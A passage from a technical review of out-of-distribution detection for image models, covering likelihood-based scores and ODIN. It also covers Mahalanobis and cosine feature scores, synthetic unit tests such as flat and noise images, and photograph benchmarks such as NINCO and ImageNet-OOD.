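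Graded smoothing has a similar effect outside vision. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that when recordings of the brain's electrical activity were resampled to look smoother in three steps, the likelihood was highest at the strongest setting. Segments with flat channels also scored high.

### Likelihood on learned representations

Ding and colleagues argue that likelihood is sound but should not be computed from pixels. Two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, while unrelated pictures with similar colours and textures can have similar pixel values. They therefore pass each image through a trained encoder, a network that reduces it to a list of numbers (768 for several of the encoders they used). A diffusion model learns the distribution of these lists for ID images, and the likelihood it assigns to a new image's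 list is the score.

With an encoder trained to classify CIFAR-10, this ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 correctly. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set and a vision transformer as the encoder, the average AUROC over four OOD sets was 95.2%, even though the density model was fitted without ID labels. Among a series of models built on one encoder, those that fitted the ID representations better also detected OOD images better.

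The results depend heavily on the encoder. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, averaged only 63.8%, and scored 41.4% on the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. Ding and colleagues note weaker results with convolutional encoders, at 82% to 83%, but a transformer called DeiT also scored only 82.9%, so convolution may not be the reason. The successful transformer had also been trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the 1,000 that counted as ID. Some of its success may come from training on objects that the test counted as out-of-distribution.

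These results fit the local-feature explanation, since fine texture can't dominate a likelihood if the encoder has discarded most of it. But discarding information adds a new way to fail, because an encoder could map a patchwork of coloured squares to the same place as some class of photographs. Ding and colleagues did not test pooling noise, but their closest set, photographs of textures, gave 94.3% with the vision transformer.

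### What graded noise can separate

The pooling series can separate some of these explanations if it is used with other images. Full-contrast squares and pooled photographs distinguish the effect of losing detail from the effect of losing contrast. Running the same images through convolutional, fully connected and transformer models would show how much of the response depends on architecture.

Compressibility and local smoothness are harder to separate, because pooling increases both. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels would separate them, since its file is tiny but every pixel differs sharply from its neighbours. Umapathi and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing repeating colour sequences. The likelihood barely varied with compressed size, which is evidence against compressed size as the cause.

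Results at any pooling size cannot show whether typical sets or model errors explain the preference for smoother images. Both explanations are consistent with a very high likelihood for Noise-32, and they differ only in its density under the true distribution of photographs, which nobody knows. An artificial data source with a known density would avoid this problem. One could train a new model on samples from a Gaussian or from an existing Glow, as Zhang and colleagues did, and then compare the true and learned densities at each pooling size. Any difference would be the model's error, though the result would hold only for that artificial source.

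## How do image classifiers respond to synthetic test images?

Serrà and colleagues devised pooling noise for density models, and Osada and colleagues tested it only on density models. No one appears to have published a test of an image classifier on pooling noise. The closest evidence comes from tests of dozens of classifiers on related images such as static, flat colours, stripes and smoothed noise.

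### Static in early tests

Noise has been part of detection experiments since Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper of 2016. A year later, Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of convolutional network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on uniform noise and clipped Gaussian noise. They compared the MSP with ODIN, their refined version of it. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, in per cent:

| Classifier and training set | Uniform, MSP | Uniform, ODIN | Gaussian, MSP | Gaussian, ODIN |
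|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 0.5 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 1.0 |

With the MSP, the Wide ResNet accepts almost no noise after training on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it after training on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model still has an AUROC of 84% for both kinds of noise, which can happen if the noise images all get similar scores. If every uniform-noise image had the same MSP, the AUROC of 84.1% would mean that 15.9% of the CIFAR-100 photographs scored below the noise. A threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs would accept all the noise, while one that accepts 80% would reject all of it.

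ODIN changes the MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

Here S(x; T) is the MSP at temperature T, and ε is the size of the shift. The detector uses the score of the shifted image. Liang and colleagues found that the shift can have a stronger effect on ID images than on foreign ones, which moves the two groups apart. They tried temperatures up to 1,000, where the softmax is almost linear:

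$$S(x;T)\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}(x)-\bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

with f̄ the average logit. The score then depends on how far the top class stands above the average of all classes, whereas the ordinary MSP depends mostly on its lead over its closest rivals.

ODIN's near-zero rates may be optimistic because Liang and colleagues tuned the detector on the same kind of noise they tested it on. They chose T and ε separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed to make little difference.

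### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* gives a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence. Its theorem concerns networks made of linear steps and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

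$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. There are only finitely many convex regions, so the point eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit of class i is α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ is row i of V. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every x one class has the largest slope vᵢ·x, and the gap between its logit and every other logit grows without limit. The softmax probability of that class therefore tends to 1.

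For example, suppose the logits of three classes grow by 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for each unit of α, and the constants are 0. The highest probability is 34% at α = 1, 67% at α = 100 and 99.995% at α = 1,000. The network's confidence rises to almost 100% even though the input has not come closer to any of the classes.

The theorem thus requires ReLU-type units, no identical rows, and inputs that can grow without limit. Images don't meet the last condition because pixel values stop at 255, so doubling a mid-grey image already makes it white. As Salehi and colleagues point out, scaling an image therefore can't push confidence arbitrarily high. Images can still get high confidence, as the early noise tests showed, but the theorem can't be used to predict which ones will.

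The theorem applies especially poorly to coarse pooling noise. Many classifiers subtract the average colour of the training photographs before the first layer, which puts mid-grey close to zero. As κ grows, pooling noise gets closer to mid-grey and further from the extreme inputs that the theorem describes. The theorem also does not apply to many newer classifiers, such as vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. These use a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU, so their logits are not linear within regions.

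For images, the paper proposes changing how the classifier is trained. Salehi and colleagues describe two versions of this training. One teaches the classifier to have low confidence on sampled OOD images. The other, called ACET, also searches near each sample for the image on which the classifier is most confident. The method lowered confidence far from the training data with little effect on ordinary test error. The classifiers in the tests below were not trained this way.

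### Seventeen unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running their 17 OOD unit tests on 26 ImageNet classifiers with up to 11 detection methods. A detector fails a test if its FPR at 95% TPR is above 10%, meaning it accepts more than 40 of the 400 images as in-distribution.

They recommend reporting the number of failed tests instead of an average FPR, since an average can hide a serious fault. A detector that accepted every black image and no other test images would have an average FPR of only 5.9% across the 17 tests. On the black test, the FPR is either 0% or 100%, because classifiers resize their inputs to a fixed size and the 400 images become practically the same input.

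Most of the striking failures involve feature-based detectors. The last step of a classifier is a linear layer that turns a feature vector φ(x), usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers, into logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far this vector lies from the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features around their own class means, shared by all classes. Using the inverse of Σ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. A low score indicates that an image is OOD.

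The cosine score uses only the angle between the feature vector and a class mean:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\max_c\frac{\mu_c^\top\phi(x)}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

Multiplying φ(x) by any positive number leaves this score unchanged but can change the Mahalanobis score a great deal.

Two other feature-based methods did poorly. **Relative Mahalanobis** takes the squared distance from an image's features to each class mean and subtracts the squared distance to the centre of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. **ViM** (virtual logit matching) finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length of the part of the image's feature vector that lies outside them. It converts this length into the logit of an extra class, and a high probability for that class means OOD.

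ViM, Mahalanobis and Relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while the cosine score did so on only 7. The table shows the FPR at 95% TPR, in per cent, for three classifiers on seven of the tests. "Pretrained" means that the classifier was first trained on ImageNet-21K, and "Rademacher" is noise in which every channel value is either 0 or 1.

| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Greys | Flat colours | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise | Rademacher |
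|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 24.5 | 100 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
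| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 41.2 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same formula can therefore work much better with one classifier than with another. With the pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis score rejects every image in these seven tests. With the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, it accepts every black, white and grey image and 27.5% of the smooth noise.

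Pretraining usually reduces the number of failures, but it doesn't remove them all in the two ConvNeXt models. After pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector rejects nearly all random flat colours but still accepts every grey. Noise-32 images differ from plain grey by only a few levels per channel, so this detector would probably accept most of them. It would probably reject most images in Constant, the full-colour set from Serrà and colleagues, so a test on Constant alone would miss the problem.

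ViM on the pretrained ViT is harder to predict. It accepts white, rejects black and accepts 46% of the greys. If it accepts the lightest greys, the boundary lies at about 54% of full brightness, which is close enough to mid-grey that Noise-32 could fall on either side. Predictions for Noise-4 or Noise-8 would be even less certain, because none of the unit tests contains low-contrast squares.

The MSP rejects all the flat images in the table, but the ConvNeXt without pretraining gives 60.5% of the horizontal stripes an MSP high enough to pass. The cosine score also fails on these stripes. Because the two scores use different information, the classifier may represent some striped patterns much as it represents one of its classes. ImageNet-1K has classes for striped things such as zebras and window shades, but Bitterwolf and colleagues do not report which labels the stripes received.

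The MSP can also do worse than the feature-based scores. With a pretrained DeiT3, another vision transformer, the MSP failed eight of the 17 tests, compared with six for the Mahalanobis score and three for the cosine score. In its worst test, the MSP accepted 72.8% of the images. No score in the comparison was safe with every classifier.

### How a flat image gets close to a class mean

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace many of the failures to the length of the feature vector. They find that images with little colour variation often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. For many classifiers, the Mahalanobis score treats short vectors as in-distribution regardless of their direction.

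This is possible because photographs themselves lie quite far from their class means. If d is the number of features, the average squared distance of the N training images from their own class means is exactly

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d$$

where y_i is the class of image i. For SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, the average is 1,024, and the threshold has to be generous enough to accept 95% of test photographs. A feature vector of all zeros lies at a squared distance of μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from the mean of class c. If this is below the threshold for any class, the detector accepts the zero vector.

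Suppose, for example, that features have two coordinates, the class means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the shared variance is 4 in every direction. A threshold of 6 on the squared distance accepts at least 95% of the points from each class. A foreign image at (5, 5) has a squared distance of 6.5 from both means, so the detector rejects it. Halving its features moves it to (2.5, 2.5) and reduces the squared distance to about 2.1, so it passes. It would also pass at (0, 0), where the squared distance is 4.

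Müller and Hein did the same with SwinV2-B and real photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the original features, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the photographs. When they doubled the feature vectors, it accepted none. It accepted all of them at about half the original length and at shorter lengths down to zero, where every image had the same feature vector.

The Mahalanobis score is highest at a class mean, although almost no photograph has features there, and an image never scores lower for being too close to the mean. Likelihood has a similar fault, according to typical-set arguments.

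Short feature vectors would also explain why the MSP rejects flat images that the Mahalanobis score accepts. If the features are close to zero, the final linear layer outputs little more than its constant terms. When these are also small, all 1,000 classes get a probability of about 0.1%, which is the lowest possible MSP.

ViM would fail for a related reason. It scales the virtual logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of the highest ordinary logit. If these two logits are equal for a photograph, the virtual class can get up to half the probability. For a flat image with features near zero, all 1,001 logits are also near zero, so the virtual class gets only about 0.1% and the image looks more in-distribution than the photograph.

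Rademacher noise fits the explanation less well. It has as much contrast as an image can have, yet the Mahalanobis detector on the ConvNeXt without pretraining accepts all of it, so a lack of variation in the image can't be the reason. Müller and Hein found that noise images also tend to produce short feature vectors in most classifiers, which could account for the result. Later layers may average the fine noise away, but Müller and Hein did not test this.

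### Why some classifiers are affected more

The Mahalanobis score rests on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under this assumption, the length of a feature vector in class c should stay close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

because random deviations across hundreds of dimensions largely average out. In SwinV2-B, however, the lengths vary much more than this, both within classes and between them. Some classes also spread out far more than others. A single covariance matrix has to average over all of them, so it overstates the spread of the compact classes and makes distances to their means look too small.

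Müller and Hein measured the mismatch by comparing the variance of each class with the shared variance in every direction and averaging the squared relative difference. A value of zero means perfect agreement. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and a pretrained DeiT3 scored 0.24, while a pretrained ViT scored only 0.05. This ViT was trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation, and its feature lengths vary about as much as a Gaussian model predicts. Its Mahalanobis scores are also uncorrelated with feature length, which would explain why this kind of classifier does so well without any correction. Müller and Hein leave open why augreg produces features with these properties.

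### Normalising the features

Their correction, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

The method then computes the class means and the shared covariance from the normalised training features and applies the same Mahalanobis formula. It needs no retraining. Every vector now has length 1, so a short feature vector can no longer pass as in-distribution merely because it is short. In the two-coordinate example, the points (5, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) both become (0.71, 0.71), so they get the same score.

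Normalisation also improves the fit of the shared covariance. The mismatch falls from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, but stays at 0.05 for the augreg ViT.

Normalisation reduces the number of failed unit tests, out of 17, from 5 to 0 for a pretrained ConvNeXtV2, from 10 to 0 for SwinV2-B and from 14 to 0 for a ViT that began as CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Müller and Hein conclude that normalisation effectively fixes the problem.

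Their full list of 39 classifiers is less flattering. The average number of failures falls from 9.1 to 3.3, and 19 classifiers no longer fail any test, compared with 4 before. But 20 still fail at least one, and these are some of the less successful cases:

| Classifier | Failures, Mahalanobis | Failures, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K only | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B, ImageNet-1K only | 14 | 15 |
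| DeiT3-S, pretrained | 17 | 11 |
| Mixer-B, pretrained | 17 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 0 | 1 |

Training data makes a large difference. Of the 21 classifiers trained on more than ImageNet-1K, 17 pass every test after normalisation, compared with only 2 of the other 18. This comparison mixes architectures and training recipes, but the pattern also holds within several families. For example, normalisation reduces the pretrained ConvNeXt-B's failures from 4 to 0 but barely improves the version without pretraining.

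The ConvNeXt-B without pretraining also shows that length can't be the whole problem. It appears to be the classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, with the same accuracy of 84.4%. In their results, the cosine score, which ignores length, passed six of the seven tests in the table. Mahalanobis++ also ignores length but passes only two of all 17 tests, so it must fail at least four of those six.

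The covariance matrix is the most likely remaining cause. The cosine score weights all directions in feature space equally, whereas the Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to those in which the training features vary widely. If the features of a flat image differ from a class mean mainly in those directions, the cosine score can reject the image while Mahalanobis++ accepts it. Müller and Hein report only the number of failures for each classifier, so we can't tell which images still pass or in which directions the features of those images lie.

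### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

The newest model families in Müller and Hein's list, EVA-02 and SigLIP, date from 2023. Both were trained further on labelled photographs to serve as ImageNet classifiers. The large EVA-02 model has the highest accuracy in the study, 90.1%, and fails no unit tests with or without normalisation. The SigLIP model is almost as accurate, at 89.4%, but its ordinary Mahalanobis detector fails 8 tests. Normalisation reduces this to 0. The three classifiers based on CLIP fail 14, 7 and 4 tests, from the smallest model to the largest, and normalisation also reduces these counts to 0.

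High accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject a black square. Even among strong classifiers, the result depends on how the detector uses the features.

CLIP can also classify images without further training. It turns a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", into a vector and compares these vectors with the image's vector. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two CLIP models this way with two scores. One is the highest cosine similarity between the image and any caption. The other, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest result.

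MCM failed one test with the smaller CLIP model, where its highest FPR was 17%, and none with the larger. Plain cosine similarity failed 15 tests with the smaller model and 14 with the larger, although it was among the most reliable scores for ordinary classifiers. The formula is the same, but with CLIP the reference vectors come from text instead of from the average features of training photographs.

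A likely explanation is that synthetic images are moderately similar to all the captions. Suppose a flat image has a similarity of 0.25 to each of 1,000 captions, while a photograph has 0.22 to the correct caption and 0.12 to the others (invented figures). The plain score ranks the flat image as more in-distribution. MCM correctly ranks the photograph higher, at 0.00111 against 0.00100, because the softmax cancels any similarity that all the captions share.

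Neither group tested vision-language models that generate text, such as chatbots that accept images. A unit test for these models would need a different design, because they have no fixed list of classes and can describe a flat grey image as flat and grey.

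## What do synthetic images test that photographs do not?

Sets of photographs used as OOD images often include objects the classifier was trained to recognise, a problem that noise images avoid. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers and left out the unclear cases. They found ImageNet-1K objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scene photographs, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of wildlife photographs. The share was 25.6% for Textures but only 2.5% for a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist, so photographic test sets can avoid heavy contamination.

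Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class. For example, Places has a category for hayfields and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. In other cases, an object from a known class happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

Contamination can make the better of two models look worse. In this invented example, a strong model recognises nearly all the known objects in the Places images and also rejects most of the truly foreign images:

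| Model | Accepts, known object present (59.5% of images) | Accepts, no known object (40.5%) | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 10% | 60.6% |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 41.9% |

The weak model makes three times as many real mistakes, yet its measured FPR is almost 19 points lower. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole and accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so it rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

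Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR by 25.6 points with the MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore also hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage over the MSP.

Pooling noise avoids all this, except that ImageNet-1K has a quilt class, and a patchwork of coloured squares could conceivably pass for a close-up of a quilt.

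### Graded changes and camera faults

Pooling noise also lets a researcher change one setting in steps and see where a score fails. The latent typicality test, for example, failed at Noise-4. The setting affects contrast as well as detail, but two photographs usually differ in too many ways for such a comparison.

Flat images also resemble real faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a broken or covered camera could produce black, white or grey images in many applications. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) simulated the failure modes of a vehicle camera and fed the resulting images to six object detectors and a self-driving agent. These systems performed worse than they did on clean images, but the experiment did not test OOD detectors.

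The synthetic images only roughly resemble camera faults. A covered camera usually records some sensor noise, whereas every pixel in the black unit test is exactly zero. An engineer could also detect a flat frame without a neural network, by checking how much its pixels vary. Noise-4, in the middle of the pooling series, has no obvious counterpart among camera faults, so it is more useful for studying a score than for imitating something a camera might produce.

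### Unfamiliar objects that look familiar

Noise images cannot test whether a detector flags an unknown object that resembles a known one. To test this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They inspected every photograph themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of which objects to look for, and excluded any that were ambiguous or showed even part of an ImageNet-1K object. Their main result is the mean false positive rate over the 64 classes, which gives each class equal weight.

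The best detector in their study was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and combined with the Mahalanobis score. It had a mean FPR of 27.5% on NINCO and rejected all 6,800 images in the 17 unit tests. But it accepted 89 of the 91 photographs of Galápagos fur seals, an FPR of 98%.

ImageNet-1K has no class for fur seals, but it has one for sea lions, which look similar. The classifier often labels the fur seals as sea lions, and their features evidently lie close enough to a class mean to pass the threshold. Other scores computed from the same classifier did not solve the problem, as ViM accepted 69 of the 91 photographs and the cosine score accepted all of them.

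The photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K's much larger set of classes labelled 92% of the photographs as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. The failing detector had also learned from ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes. That final training may have removed the distinction, since it did not reward keeping it. Alternatively, the features may still contain the distinction, but in directions that the Mahalanobis score weights too lightly.

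Some of the other difficult classes are easier for people. The same detector accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it often confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants.

### Do the two kinds of test rank detectors alike?

The table compares how well detectors from Bitterwolf and colleagues' study performed on NINCO with how many unit tests they failed. Two of the scores are new here. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of the 1,000th-closest training image. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, recomputes the logits, and then takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

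| Classifier | Score | Mean FPR on NINCO (%) | Unit tests failed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | ReAct | 40.5 | 0 |
| | ViM | 41.5 | 4 |
| | Relative Mahalanobis | 42.4 | 5 |
| | Cosine | 44.2 | 0 |
| | MSP | 47.2 | 1 |
| | Mahalanobis | 49.6 | 4 |
| | KNN | 51.8 | 0 |
| ViT-B, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 0 |
| | KNN | 62.7 | 0 |
| BiT-S, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 83.5 | 0 |

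With the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, ViM does slightly better than the cosine score on the photographs in NINCO, by 2.7 points. But ViM accepts every flat black, white or grey image, while the cosine score accepts none. The difference on flat images is far more reliable than the one on photographs, which is an average over classes where the two scores behave very differently. ViM accepts 61% of the gramophones and the cosine score accepts none, but for one species of cyanobacterium, ViM accepts 6% and the cosine score accepts 85%, so a different choice of classes could easily change which score does better on photographs.

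Across all 11 scores tested with this ConvNeXt, the rank correlation between mean FPR on NINCO and the number of failed unit tests is only about 0.15, so a score's performance on one kind of test is a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

The last row is the most extreme case. With the Mahalanobis score, BiT-S, a large convolutional network, rejects every unit-test image but accepts 83.5% of NINCO on average. The unit tests also do not distinguish between most of the scores on the pretrained ViT-B. Ten of the 11 pass all 17 tests, although their mean FPRs on NINCO range from 27.5% to 62.7%.

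### Content and appearance

A noise image differs from a training photograph in both content and appearance, so its rejection doesn't reveal which difference the detector picked up. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define three kinds of test image by separating the two:

| Kind | Looks like the training images | Shows a known class |
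|---|---|---|
| Shifted | No | Yes |
| Near OOD | Yes | No |
| Far OOD | No | No |

By these definitions, a sketch of a goldfish is Shifted for an ImageNet-1K classifier, a photograph of a fur seal is Near OOD, and pooling noise is Far OOD.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to change content while keeping appearance the same. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the known ones, excluding violas, for example, because they look like violins. They also removed all living things, including fur seals, because the category labels for them were inconsistent. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are therefore complementary, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses both.

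Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for four of the scores. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. In the last column, they are sketches of ImageNet-1K classes, which a detector of new content should still accept.

| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
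|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

OpenImage-O comes from a different source, so its photographs may differ from ImageNet's in appearance as well as class. ViM's lead over the MSP on this set disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats the MSP by as much as one point. The last column shows that ViM usually rates a sketch of a known class as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown object. All the scores in the study have this fault, but the MSP has it least.

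In a similar example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the image's MSP remained higher than that of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its ViM score was higher than that of over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but only 62% afterward.

The experiment most relevant to noise tests used ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about which images are ID, so a detector built on it should score an AUROC of about 50% on every test. The detectors did score roughly that on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag heavily blurred photographs as OOD and to rate noisy photographs as more ID than clean ones. Some of a detector's response to blur and noise can therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from training. Yang and colleagues didn't try pooling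 noise, but because it varies both smoothness and fine detail, an untrained copy of the classifier would be a useful control in any test that uses it.

These results do not show that every detector relies mainly on appearance. All 13 networks are convolutional and none was pretrained on a larger dataset, whereas the Mahalanobis score does best on NINCO with pretrained transformers.

### Synthetic images that resemble photographs

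Mukhoti and colleagues generate Near OOD images with a generative adversarial network. They train it to stay visually close to the training photographs while making an ensemble of T classifiers disagree about the label. They measure the disagreement by

$$I(x)\approx H\!\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\right]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\bigl[p_t(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where p_t is the softmax output of classifier t and H is entropy. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another that it shows a dog, the average prediction is 50–50 and the disagreement is 1 bit. If both classifiers give 50–50 themselves, it is 0, because they agree that the label is uncertain.

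The generated ImageNet images contain patches of real classes, arranged so oddly that the object is unrecognisable. They are harder to detect than most photograph sets. For a ViT-B/16, the MSP has an AUROC of 75.7% on them, compared with 90.8% on OpenImage-O and 90.2% on Textures. The five detection scores tested on this transformer rank in the same order on the generated images as on all four photograph sets, so results on synthetic images can carry over to photographs even when the images don't show a real object.

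There are several reasons for caution:

- Two of the four photograph sets are Species and ImageNet-O, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found 57.0% and 20.2% contamination. If 57% of the images are indistinguishable from ID images, even perfect detection of the rest gives an AUROC of only about 71.5%. This may be why Species was the one set that looked harder than the generated images.
- The transformers were tested without the Mahalanobis score or ViM, the kinds of score whose results differ most between photographs and flat images.
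- The results for convolutional networks look unusually low. The MSP of a ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 58.2% on OpenImage-O, while Yang and colleagues' 13 convolutional networks averaged 84.6%. The paper doesn't explain why its figure is so low.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and benchmarks will not solve the underlying problem. Having unusual features or being hard to label is not the same as coming from a different distribution, and training only on known classes does not push a classifier to learn the features that would distinguish unknown ones.

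In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the OOD images. The training task did not require any features that separate cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

They divide the errors of feature-based detectors into two main parts. To estimate the first, they train a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, with examples of both. They call the error that remains irreducible because the features are too similar for this classifier to separate, though a nonlinear classifier might still separate some of them. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

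The second part comes from features that differ for reasons unrelated to the OOD set. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed OOD examples to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect.

Their evidence on logit-based scores includes the "striped" images in Textures, which these scores could not distinguish from ID images. Some of these images may in fact be ID, since Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the stripes often belong to zebras, an ImageNet-1K class. A second example avoids this problem by using ImageNet photographs that are clearly ID but have several valid labels, which makes a classifier uncertain. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC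 of only about 60%.

Only part of the argument applies to noise. The pretrained ConvNeXt-B's features distinguish flat images from photographs, since the cosine score can use them to reject the flat images that ViM and the Mahalanobis score accept. Accepting those images matches the second kind of error, which a better score can fix without new training. Errors on fur seals may be harder to fix if the classifier has discarded the information that distinguishes them from sea lions.

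The argument does apply to the MSP, which rejects flat images only because the classifier labels them with low confidence. The MSP fails to reject the horizontal stripes that some classifiers label with high confidence.

One remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train it on OOD examples, but this class can miss images unlike those examples. Li and colleagues tried it with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the OOD examples. The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on noise would probably do little to help detect fur seals for the same reason. Training on photographs may not help with simple images either. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier photographs, detection improved on most test sets of new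 classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits.

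## What can be concluded when a detector passes or fails?

A detector that regularly accepts even one kind of image unlike its training data, however artificial, does not reject all such images. Passing the test doesn't show that a detector rejects them all, because the test covers only one kind.

Osada and colleagues aim to detect any type of OOD image, with an AUROC of 60% as the pass mark. The iResNet version of their mixture falls short of that aim because its AUROC on Noise-4 was 10.8%. The Glow version passed all 12 OOD sets for CIFAR-10, six of photographs and six of noise, but it could fail on a thirteenth. The researchers acknowledge a large gap in their tests, which measured whether the method can tell image collections apart but not whether it can spot unfamiliar objects.

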